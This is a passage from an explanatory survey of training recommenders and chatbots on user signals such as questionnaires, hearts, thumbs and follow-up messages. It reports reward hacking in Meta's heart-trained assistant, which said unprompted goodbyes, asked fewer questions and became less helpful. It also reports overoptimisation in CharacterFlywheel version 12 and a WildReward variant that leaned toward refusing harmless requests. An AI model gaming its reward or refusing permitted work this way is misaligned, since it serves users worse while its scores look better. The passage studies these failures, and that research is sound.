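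In offline tests on two parts of the platform, EASQ put a video with a good questionnaire answer first 47.7% and 51.1% of the time. The researchers' own version of the Google imputation network managed 44.6% and 44.9%. They then ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of traffic, with these changes from the existing recommender:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
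| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The questionnaire results improved in both settings without any loss of engagement. A measure of how often people answered the questionnaire also rose, by 1.6% and 1.7%, so a change in who answered may explain some of the gain in satisfaction. The test had no arm with an imputation system, so the only evidence that EASQ works better than imputation is the offline comparison.

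### Borrowing from similar users and reading clicks

Other methods fill gaps without a trained satisfaction model. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, assume that people with similar histories react similarly. To estimate how a user would respond to an unseen video, their method finds the most similar users with known responses and averages those responses. It then reduces the estimate according to how different those users are:

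reward = neighbours' average response × (1 − average distance to the neighbours).

If the neighbours' average response is 0.8, the reward is 0.72 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.40 at a distance of 0.5. The policy therefore avoids videos whose appeal can only be estimated from people unlike the user. Another term in the reward encourages variety.

The researchers tested ROLeR on four public datasets. The most informative is KuaiRec, because its test portion records how 1,411 users responded to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so few responses have to be guessed. ROLeR earned an average total reward of 33.2 per simulated session there, compared with 20.5 for the earlier method DORL and 36.7 for a policy trained on the true test rewards. On KuaiRand, whose training data cover only 0.7% of user–video pairs, the advantage was smaller (13.5 against 11.9).

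The ROLeR experiments used viewing time and clicks as rewards and did not include a live test. They show that data from similar users can help predict behaviour, which is easier to observe than satisfaction. Averaging across similar users also disadvantages anyone with an unusual need, because their response is estimated from people who don't share that need.

Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Surveys Without Questions*, tried to infer ratings from clicks alone. The team, mostly at Adobe, used about 53,000 customer journeys from the laptop section of an electronics shop's website. Their only reward was 1 for a purchase. From this they learned a value for each point in a journey, the expected discounted reward from there on, using temporal-difference learning:

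new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value after the next click − old value).

Here α sets the size of each correction. Repeating these corrections over many journeys carries information about purchases back to earlier clicks. The researchers treat a rise in value as a good experience and a fall as a bad one. If opening a product page raises the value from 0.10 to 0.16, the page gets a good rating, even if the customer never answers a survey.

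The team checked these inferred ratings against a pop-up survey that had answers for 0.7% of all journeys. The direction of the last change in value matched the survey answer (good or poor) 63% of the time, and a comparison over two clicks matched it 66% of the time. This is a weak result, because the reported precision and recall imply that about 61% of the answers were good, so always guessing "good" would have been almost as accurate.

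The inferred ratings predicted who would buy much better than survey answers did, scoring 0.73 against 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the method learned its values from purchases, so this doesn't show that it measures experience. A customer who came to compare specifications, found them and left may have been satisfied. The method is more useful for finding troublesome pages, since survey answers cover the whole visit. For example, going straight from the home page to a product page raised the value in only 16% to 22% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for going to a category page.

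### Predicting an outcome before it arrives

For delayed outcomes, engineers often use a surrogate. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, give the example of using cholesterol to judge a treatment meant to prevent heart disease. A company can do the same by learning from past users how an early measurement S relates to a late outcome Y. It calculates the average late outcome for each value of S, written h(S), and then estimates

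effect on the late outcome = average h(S) with the new version − average h(S) with the old version.

This is valid if users with the same early measurements have the same expected late outcome whichever version they used:

average of Y given S and the new version = average of Y given S and the old version = h(S).

The version must therefore affect the late outcome Y only through what the early measurements S record. A strong correlation between S and Y in past data is not enough.

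Suppose a podcast app adds frequent reminders. Its surrogate is whether a listener was active on at least three days in the first week, and its late outcome is whether the listener still uses the app on day 60.

| | Old version | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Active on three or more days in week one | 40% | 60% |
| Share of these still listening on day 60 | 50% | 35% |
| Share of the others still listening on day 60 | 10% | 5% |
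| Day-60 listeners predicted from the surrogate | 26% | 34% |
| Actual day-60 listeners | 26% | 23% |

The surrogate predicts a gain of 8 points, but the app loses 3. Reminders bring people back in the first week but also annoy them, and the annoyance hurts the day-60 result without lowering first-week activity. A second early measurement, such as how many people mute the reminders, might reveal the annoyance. But the company has to let some tests run until the late outcomes arrive to find out whether this measurement captures enough of the annoyance.

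### Choosing podcasts before the results are in

Spotify faced this delay with new podcasts. Its earlier work on 60-day listening relied on past data, which a show released last week doesn't have. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) defined the reward as the number of days a listener plays the show in the 59 days after a successful recommendation. The bandit can wait two months for the full reward or use a quick proxy such as the first few days of listening. The researchers combined both kinds of information, because the reward becomes more predictable with each day.

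Their method, a Bayesian filter, starts from what usually happens with new shows and updates that belief as listening data arrive. A simplified version with invented figures uses one early measurement. Suppose past shows averaged 5 active days per listener over the full period, with a standard deviation of 3 between shows. In the first week they averaged 1 active day, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two averages had a correlation of 0.8. Individual listeners also vary in the first week, with a standard deviation of 2 days. If a new show averages 1.6 active days among its first n listeners, the updated estimate is

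5 + [0.8 × 0.5 × 3 / (0.5² + 2²/n)] × (1.6 − 1).

| Listeners observed for one week | Estimated active days over 59 days | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 7.9 | 1.8 |

With ten listeners, the good first week could be luck, so the estimate moves only a little. Even with unlimited listeners, some uncertainty remains until the later weeks are observed, because the first week predicts them imperfectly. A method that treated the first week as a perfect surrogate would ignore this uncertainty and could settle on the wrong show too early. The real filter applies the same kind of update to all 59 daily records, including those of listeners observed for only a few days.

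The bandit uses Thompson sampling to choose which shows to recommend while it is still learning. It draws one plausible value for each show from its current belief and recommends the show with the highest draw. In the example, a show with ten listeners would get a higher draw than an otherwise identical one with 100 listeners about a third of the time, so it would still be recommended sometimes. A clearly poor show would soon almost never be recommended.

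In experiments with Spotify data, McDonald and colleagues could predict the full reward accurately after a few days, and their bandit found good shows much faster than bandits that used short-term proxies or waited for complete results. Zhang and colleagues later proved that the bandit loses less reward when early listening is more informative about the final outcome, even before any full reward has arrived. In their A/B test at Spotify, using the partial results brought a large benefit, and the company made the idea a core part of its recommender.

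The filter depends on new shows following the same listening patterns as earlier ones. If most earlier shows were open-ended, it would overrate a six-part serial that drew heavy listening for two weeks and none afterwards. Information about the type of show can reduce this error, and later data will correct it, but only after the app has recommended the serial too often. The method solves the problem of delay, but two months of listening is still a measure of engagement and doesn't show whether listeners are better off.

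### The long-term value of a list

A recommendation can also affect later visits, for example by introducing a viewer to a new subject. Sequential reinforcement learning can account for this, but most recommenders show a list, and there are nearly 10²⁷ ways to choose and order ten videos from 500. No system could try every list or learn a separate long-term value for each.

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, solved this with a method called SlateQ, which calculates a list's value from the values of its items. It needs two assumptions about users:

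- A user picks at most one item from each list. Picking nothing counts as a choice, and returning to the list for another item counts as a new decision.
- The immediate reward and the user's later behaviour depend only on the item picked. The other items on the list make no difference once the user has chosen.

The method also needs a choice model, which predicts the probability that a user in situation s will pick item i from list A. Under these assumptions,

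value of list A = sum over its items of [ probability of picking i from A × long-term value of i once picked ].

By the first assumption, the list's expected reward is the sum of the items' rewards, each multiplied by the probability that the user picks that item. The same weighting applies to what happens afterwards. By the second assumption, each item's reward and consequences are the same on every list, so they combine into one long-term value per item. The system learns these values from the items users pick, and what it learns about a video on one list applies to every other list.

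Suppose a list has room for two of three videos. Each video has an appeal, and the user picks a video with probability equal to its share of the total appeal on the list. The user can also pick nothing, which has an appeal of 2 and a long-term value of 5.

| Video | Appeal | Long-term value once picked |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational clip | 6 | 10 |
| Documentary | 2 | 30 |
| Concert | 2 | 20 |

A list with the clip and the documentary has an 80% chance of a pick and is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 13. A list with the documentary and the concert has only a 67% chance of a pick but is worth (30 + 20 + 5)/3 = 18.3. Leaving out the clip, the most clickable video, makes the list better because the clip draws viewers away from the other two.

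Ie and colleagues show that a computer can find the best list efficiently under this kind of choice model. For their live test, they used a faster shortcut that ranks items by appeal multiplied by long-term value. This shortcut is not guaranteed to find the best list, and it fails in this example because it ranks the clip, which scores 60, above the concert, which scores 40.

The assumptions suit a page where people watch one video at a time better than a social feed, where users read many posts without clicking and a hostile headline can change someone's mood even if they never open the article. The choice model can also be wrong. In a simulation where users scanned the list from top to bottom, contrary to the model, SlateQ still earned 4% to 5% more than random recommendations, and a short-sighted recommender earned 2% more than random. The simulation kept the two main assumptions, so it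 doesn't show how SlateQ would perform on a social feed.

In a three-week test on YouTube's homepage, the researchers compared SlateQ with the existing system, which optimised immediate engagement. Both used the same inputs and network structure, but SlateQ also counted later visits, discounted by the time elapsed. SlateQ's users spent significantly more time engaged per session. Engagement was also the reward, so the test doesn't show that viewers were more satisfied. The formula works for any reward that depends only on the item picked, which would include imputed satisfaction.

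## Reward models trained on thumbs and hearts

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training reward models on users' reactions to its chatbots. One team trained the company's assistant to earn more hearts. The other team tried similar models on chatbot characters and decided not to use them as a direct reward.

### Chai's early experiments

Chai, a smaller company, had tried the idea first. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on the app's logs. The chatbot generated four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers compared three reward models with no reward model in a 30-day A/B test.

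| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back, so even two measures of engagement can rank replies differently. Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were the maximum four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%. Chai wanted engaging chatbots and measured only engagement, so the study doesn't show whether the extra hours benefited users.

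### Choosing the heart

Users of Meta's assistant can give an answer a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to longer-term satisfaction. They used retention as a proxy for longer-term satisfaction, defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after first using the assistant. They checked how each signal on a user's first day predicted retention, controlling for how much the person had used the assistant that day.

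| A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day answers with a | Change in the odds of retention |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The team chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link to retention. But this link is weak evidence that earning more hearts will keep users, because people who already like the assistant probably leave more hearts and return more often, whatever it writes. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be tiny. Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of answers, so a rise of 10 points is a hundred times the average rate. The best version in the later A/B test raised the rate by 0.028 points, which would improve the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

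### Training the heart model

The team built a training set of a million answers from real conversations, each with up to ten turns of history. Random sampling would have yielded only about 1,000 answers with hearts, so the team oversampled them to make up 10% of the set. They then trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, to predict whether an answer would get a heart.

Oversampling inflates the model's probabilities. To undo this, it helps to work in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999 in real use and 0.1/0.9 in the training set, which is 111 times higher. If the engineers sampled at random among the answers with hearts and among those without, they multiplied the odds for every kind of answer by the same 111. Since ln 111 = 4.7,

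real log-odds = model's log-odds − 4.7.

An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 in the training set and 1/111 in real use, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

| Model's output | Real chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction never changes how answers rank, so it makes no difference when engineers pick the best of several answers to a prompt, but it does matter when they average scores. Suppose one assistant scores 0.5 on every answer, while another scores 0.1 on half its answers and 0.9 on the rest. Both average 0.5, but the first would get hearts on 0.9% of its answers and the second on 3.8%.

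On later conversations, the model scored answers with a heart above answers without one 85% of the time. Much of this accuracy could come from recognising the kind of conversation, because hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A model can therefore do well on this comparison without being able to tell a good reply from a bad one.

Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to compare answers from ratings of single answers. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. The result is encouraging, but the random choice made good and bad labels equally likely for every prompt. Users give hearts much more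 often in some conversations than in others, so the test left out one of the main difficulties.

The team also found two faults in the trained model. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

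### Predicting hearts before launch

The team first used the heart model to predict how a new version of the assistant would do. They took ten versions not trained for hearts, had each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the model's scores for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that the versions produced in A/B tests.

With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99. Even 0.80 would be useful, because engineers could score 10,000 answers instead of exposing a million users' messages to an inferior assistant. But the result applies to versions that differed for reasons other than being trained to raise the score. An assistant trained to raise it may do so in ways that none of the ten versions did.

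### What training for hearts changed

Han and colleagues next trained a 70-billion-parameter assistant with three reward models: the heart model and two based on annotators' comparisons, for helpfulness and safety. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The team fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and varied only the weight on hearts.

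| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart model's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The heart rate rose from 0.1% to about 0.11% with the moderate version and 0.128% with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the relative gain is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user can leave many hearts. The aggressive version's gain is large enough to remain statistically significant after accounting for this, but the moderate version's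 may not be.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. If they are typical of individual prompts, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The aggressive version was noticeably less helpful than the baseline, but still useful.

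The team read samples of the answers and found the new versions more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Answer length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users had already left most of them. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart model mainly captured tone. It would be wrong to read a 28% rise in hearts as a 28% rise in usefulness, though a company could reasonably want a warmer assistant.

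### Why goodbyes scored well

Training for hearts also led the assistant to end conversations that users had not finished. When one person greeted the moderate version, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish several times to the aggressive version, it said goodbye each time.

The cause was in the training data. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the assistant is usually saying goodbye too. Answers containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average answer to have a heart, even though people were giving it for the whole conversation.

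The heart model's input included the earlier turns, so in principle it could have learned that a farewell suits only someone who is leaving. However, earlier assistants presumably rarely said goodbye to people who had just said hello, so the logs would have contained few bad reactions to this. Training then produced many such goodbyes. The reward also scored each answer separately, so the assistant received no penalty for ending the conversation with a premature goodbye.

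Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This probably has the same cause, since a question prolongs the conversation and users tend to give hearts when it ends. The drop in questions may matter more than the goodbyes, because an assistant that asks fewer questions has to guess more often what the user needs.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the 28% rise in hearts. The aggressive version used it in an extra 2.1% of answers. If those answers had earned hearts at twice the average rate, total hearts would have risen by about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from the warmer tone, or from closing remarks that didn't use the word.

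To fix this, the team lowered the weight on hearts. The moderate version did not repeat its goodbyes as the aggressive one did, but it still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Lowering the weight therefore reduced the problem without removing its cause.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

In the other Meta project, CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues instead tried to make the company's chatbot characters, which users can create themselves, more engaging. They built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went out to users afterwards.

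Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. The team collected recent conversations, and annotators compared alternative replies for how engaging they were.
2. Engineers trained a preference model on these comparisons. Separately, they trained user-signal models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.
3. For each prompt, one of the team's models wrote several replies. If the best one scored above a threshold, it joined the training data for the next version. This step is called rejection sampling.
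4. After training on this data, the new version went through reinforcement learning, with the annotator-based preference model as the main source of reward.
5. In a seven-day A/B test, the team compared the new version with the one then in use.

The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is how regularly people used the characters over the week. Depth is how much they used them, averaged over those who used them at all. The two need to be read together, because a version that drove away casual users could raise depth without anyone using the characters more.

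The table also gives two win rates for each version. A win rate is how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The team calculated one on prompts from users' conversations and the other on prompts from internal conversations, in which data vendors, researchers and content specialists tested the characters.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
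|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, though version 8's results were too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The gains were often large, but not all of them came from better rewards. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and that feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. Version 10 began sending pictures without being asked.

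The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8%, over the period before launch and the first version after it. But the A/B results don't measure whether users were satisfied with the time they spent or better off for it, so an extra hour spent talking to a character out of loneliness counts as a success.

### What went wrong with version 12

Before its A/B test, version 12 looked like the best yet on users' conversations, where the preference model favoured it over its predecessor 70.7% of the time. On internal conversations, the model favoured it only 43.7% of the time. The A/B test then showed no real change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth.

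Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overoptimised the chatbot, pushing it towards replies that the preference model scored highly but could not judge reliably. They set a ceiling of 65% for later win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

Their own results support the warning about gaps better than they support the ceiling. Version 11 had exceeded 65% and done very well. Version 14 reached 68.1% after the team had adopted the ceiling, so a strict limit would have blocked the version with the largest gain in breadth. The gap between win rates was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. With only one failure, though, the safe limit for either measure is unknown.

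Both win rates came from preference models trained on annotators' comparisons, including some on users' conversations. Version 12 therefore shows that a reward model built from carefully collected comparisons can also fail when engineers optimise too hard against it. It is not evidence that thumbs make a worse reward than annotators' comparisons.

Preference models also go out of date. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from that month's batch, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. Retraining the model with each new batch raised its accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74%. An old reward model may be little better than chance at judging a new chatbot's replies.

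Some unwanted habits come from the prompts rather than the reward. The team removed every emoji from the text before scoring it, so that emojis could not affect the reward, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so the team also had to clean up the prompts.

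### Four biases in the user-signal models

In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversations mostly agreed with the annotator-based model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, because they found four biases that training could exploit:

- **Late thumbs.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, then give it to the final answer. The model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
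- **Friendly endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, flattery and good wishes are common. The model learns to reward these, much as the heart model rewarded goodbyes.
- **Uneven topics.** The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict ratings by recognising the topic and learn little about quality.
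- **Earlier turns.** The model gives too much weight to whether the user already seemed happy, and too little to the latest reply.

The last two have the same cause. A thumbs-up depends on the conversation as well as the reply, and a model trained on single ratings can use either to predict it. Suppose 95% of rated pictures get a thumbs-up but only 60% of rated role-play replies do. A model that outputs 0.95 for every picture and 0.60 for every role-play reply predicts ratings fairly well, but it can't choose between two replies to the same message. Annotators' comparisons avoid this problem because both replies follow the same conversation.

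The team therefore used the thumbs-up and continuation models only as extra scores when selecting training data. There, the scores only help select from replies that existing chatbots have written. Reinforcement learning would keep adjusting the chatbot towards whatever raises the score, including replies unlike any that users have rated. Nie and colleagues based this decision on the four biases and their experience with version 12. They report no A/B test that used a user-signal model as the direct reward, so the goodbyes that Han and colleagues reported remain the clearer evidence of the effects of doing so.

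### Training on thumbs without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the ratings. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a prompt, an answer and a label of good or bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists thumbs ratings from live products among the data suited to KTO.

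The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. KTO measures how much training has changed an answer's probability and compares that with how far the assistant has drifted in general:

r = ln(policy's probability of the answer / reference model's probability)

z = average of r over the policy's own answers

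loss for a good answer = λ_good × [1 − sigmoid(β(r − z))]

loss for a bad answer = λ_bad × [1 − sigmoid(β(z − r))].

The average z, which serves as the reference point, is the KL divergence from the reference model. Engineers estimate it roughly by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λ values weight the good and bad examples.

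With β = 0.1 and λ_good = 1, the loss on a good answer is 0.5 before training, when r and z are both 0. If training makes the answer about 150 times as likely, r is 5 and the loss falls to 0.38. But if the assistant has drifted so much in general that z is also 5, the loss is still 0.5. To lower its loss, the assistant therefore has to raise the probability of what distinguishes the good answers, because crude changes that affect everything it writes raise z along with r.

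The curve also flattens at both ends, so training largely ignores answers whose ratings conflict strongly with what the assistant has learned. At r − z = −50, an answer rated good has about one thirty-eighth of the influence it has at zero. With the logarithmic loss common in other methods, its influence would have doubled. The flattening helps when a rating is a mistake. If one user gives a thumbs-up to a wrong answer while hundreds reject similar ones, the stray rating gradually loses its effect.

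The same property does harm when most ratings are wrong in the same way. If users usually vote down unwelcome facts, KTO treats the few upvotes for those facts as mistakes and gives them little weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and that it tends to resolve disagreements in favour of the majority.

KTO can handle unequal numbers of good and bad ratings. The KTO paper recommends choosing the weights λ_good and λ_bad so that good examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. With nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down and λ_good set to 1, λ_bad should be between 6 and 9. With 90% of the good examples removed from one dataset and the weights adjusted, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

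Hearts would be a much harder case. With 999 unmarked answers for every heart, the rule would give each heart a weight of 1,000 or more, far above any weight in that test. KTO would also treat every unmarked answer as bad, even though most users just didn't react. It is better suited to products that collect both thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of up to 30 billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) suggested that single labels can work so well because training a classifier to separate good answers from bad ones also reduces DPO's loss on pairs. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues made their good and bad labels by splitting up existing comparisons,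 which are cleaner than ratings from the public.

Results with feedback from real users have been less impressive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained two small models with KTO on reactions that a language model had identified in users' follow-up messages. The stronger model, Vicuna-7B, barely changed on a test of short questions. On harder requests taken from real use, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with data from one website and to 24.3 with data from another. The weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved greatly with one dataset and much less with the other. The labels contained the language model's errors as well as the users', so the test may understate what feedback buttons could achieve. But some of the praise was itself misleading, because users had given it to encourage the chatbot to break its safety rules.

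KTO also learns from logged answers, which become outdated as the assistant changes. Training on fresh answers usually works better, but *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) found that variants of KTO and similar methods could do as well with old data by choosing more carefully which parts of it to learn from.

### Launch check, data filter or direct reward

A company can use a user-signal model in three ways, which differ mainly in how much they let the assistant exploit the model's errors.

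| Use | What engineers do with the score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Launch check | Compare a new version with the old one before release | Approving a friendlier but less useful assistant |
| Data filter | Help choose which answers enter the training data | Passing the model's biases into each new version |
| Direct reward | Train the assistant to raise the score | Producing whatever earns the score, such as needless goodbyes |

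The launch check is the use with the best evidence behind it, provided that engineers don't also train the assistant on the same score. It works well for detecting a version that users will like less. It isn't enough to justify a release, because the aggressive version of Meta's assistant had the highest heart score of the three versions and would have passed easily. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Simple counts are also useful. A tally of goodbyes and follow-up questions would have revealed the aggressive version's problem at once.

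A data filter puts more pressure on the assistant, but engineers can limit it by relying mainly on annotators' judgements, as Nie and colleagues did. Selecting answers doesn't make training safe by itself. Han and colleagues also trained by picking the best of four answers, and their model produced goodbyes because the heart score alone decided which answer won on the prompts where it was used, over thousands of training steps. The effects of even a mild filter can accumulate if each version learns from answers the previous one wrote, so engineers need to watch for trends over several releases.

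Using the model as a direct reward produced the clearest gain in hearts and the clearest damage. This approach is easiest to justify when the company wants what the signal mostly measures, such as a warmer tone. For broader goals, engineers need a way to stop the assistant from becoming less useful to earn more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high heart score only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness. The assistant would then be rewarded for saying goodbye to someone who is leaving, but not to someone who has just said hello. The researchers have not yet tested this, and it would work only as far as the helpfulness model can tell these cases apart.

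## Feedback read from what users say and do next

Most users never press a rating button, but nearly all do something after an answer appears. They rephrase the question, correct a mistake, say thanks, edit the text, accept a code suggestion or leave. Users of Meta's assistant leave a heart on about one answer in a thousand. By contrast, about a quarter of user messages in a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations retry an earlier request with a correction or clarification (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*). Unlike a thumbs-down, a correction also shows what was wrong with the answer.

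The difficulty is that the same reaction can mean opposite things.

| Reaction | If the system did well | If it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The session ends after one answer | The user got what they came for | The user gave up |
| The user asks a related question | The answer made them curious | The answer left something out |
| The user opens a web page below an AI summary | They want to explore further | The summary didn't help |
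| The user ignores a code suggestion | They were still reading it | The suggestion was wrong |

The same ambiguity affected Meta's models for predicting whether a user would continue a chat. Even a click doesn't always mean that the user liked the item. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

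A language model can use context to interpret a user's reaction in a message, but engineers have to set the meaning of keystrokes and clicks by rule or infer it from data.

### What follow-up messages contain

Two teams have classified messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, sampled 10,000 follow-ups and found that 82% gave no explicit verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. When opening messages are excluded from Jin and colleagues' figures, about 36% of follow-ups retried the request with new information and 2% were positive. The gap between 17% and 36% probably arises because Jin and colleagues count any refinement of a request as feedback, even when the first answer was reasonable given what the user had asked.

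Labelling these messages introduces further errors. Liu and colleagues, whose KTO experiments with such labels gave disappointing results, compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. The model identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Peng and colleagues used a newer model, gpt-oss-120b, and found its positive and negative labels mostly accurate when they checked a sample by hand.

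### WildReward's five levels of satisfaction

Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model, WildReward, without any comparisons from annotators. They sorted follow-ups into five levels:

1. explicit rejection;
2. error correction;
3. neutral or ambiguous;
4. positive engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question;
5. explicit satisfaction.

The labelling model assigned the neutral level unless there was strong evidence for another. The team then relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a similar exchange within two turns. They dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 answers on four levels.

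They also looked for correct refusals that the raw labels counted as bad answers because the user objected when the assistant declined a dangerous request. They found and fixed 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. The table shows how this affected results for the smaller of their two reward models on pairs of answers from a standard benchmark.

| Training data | Prefers refusing a harmful request | Prefers answering a harmless request |
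|---|---|---|
| With the 572 fixes | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

The fixes made the model much better on harmful requests but also made it favour refusal on more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement, but the refusals also matter because a policy trained on this reward could become overcautious.

The remaining levels have an order but no natural spacing. An error correction is better than a rejection, but nobody knows by how much. WildReward therefore uses an ordinal loss, which turns each label into three yes/no questions. With the four levels numbered y = 1 to 4, the model predicts the probability that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss is the sum of the three cross-entropy losses, and its score for an answer is

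score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

Suppose the three predictions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which give a score of 2.4. If the user's reaction was an error correction (level 2), the right answers are yes, no and no, and the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9 = 0.72. If the user was explicitly satisfied (level 4), the loss is 3.32. The loss is therefore larger when the prediction is further from the label. Training makes no assumption about how far apart the levels are, but the final score treats them as evenly spaced because it counts each step up as one point.

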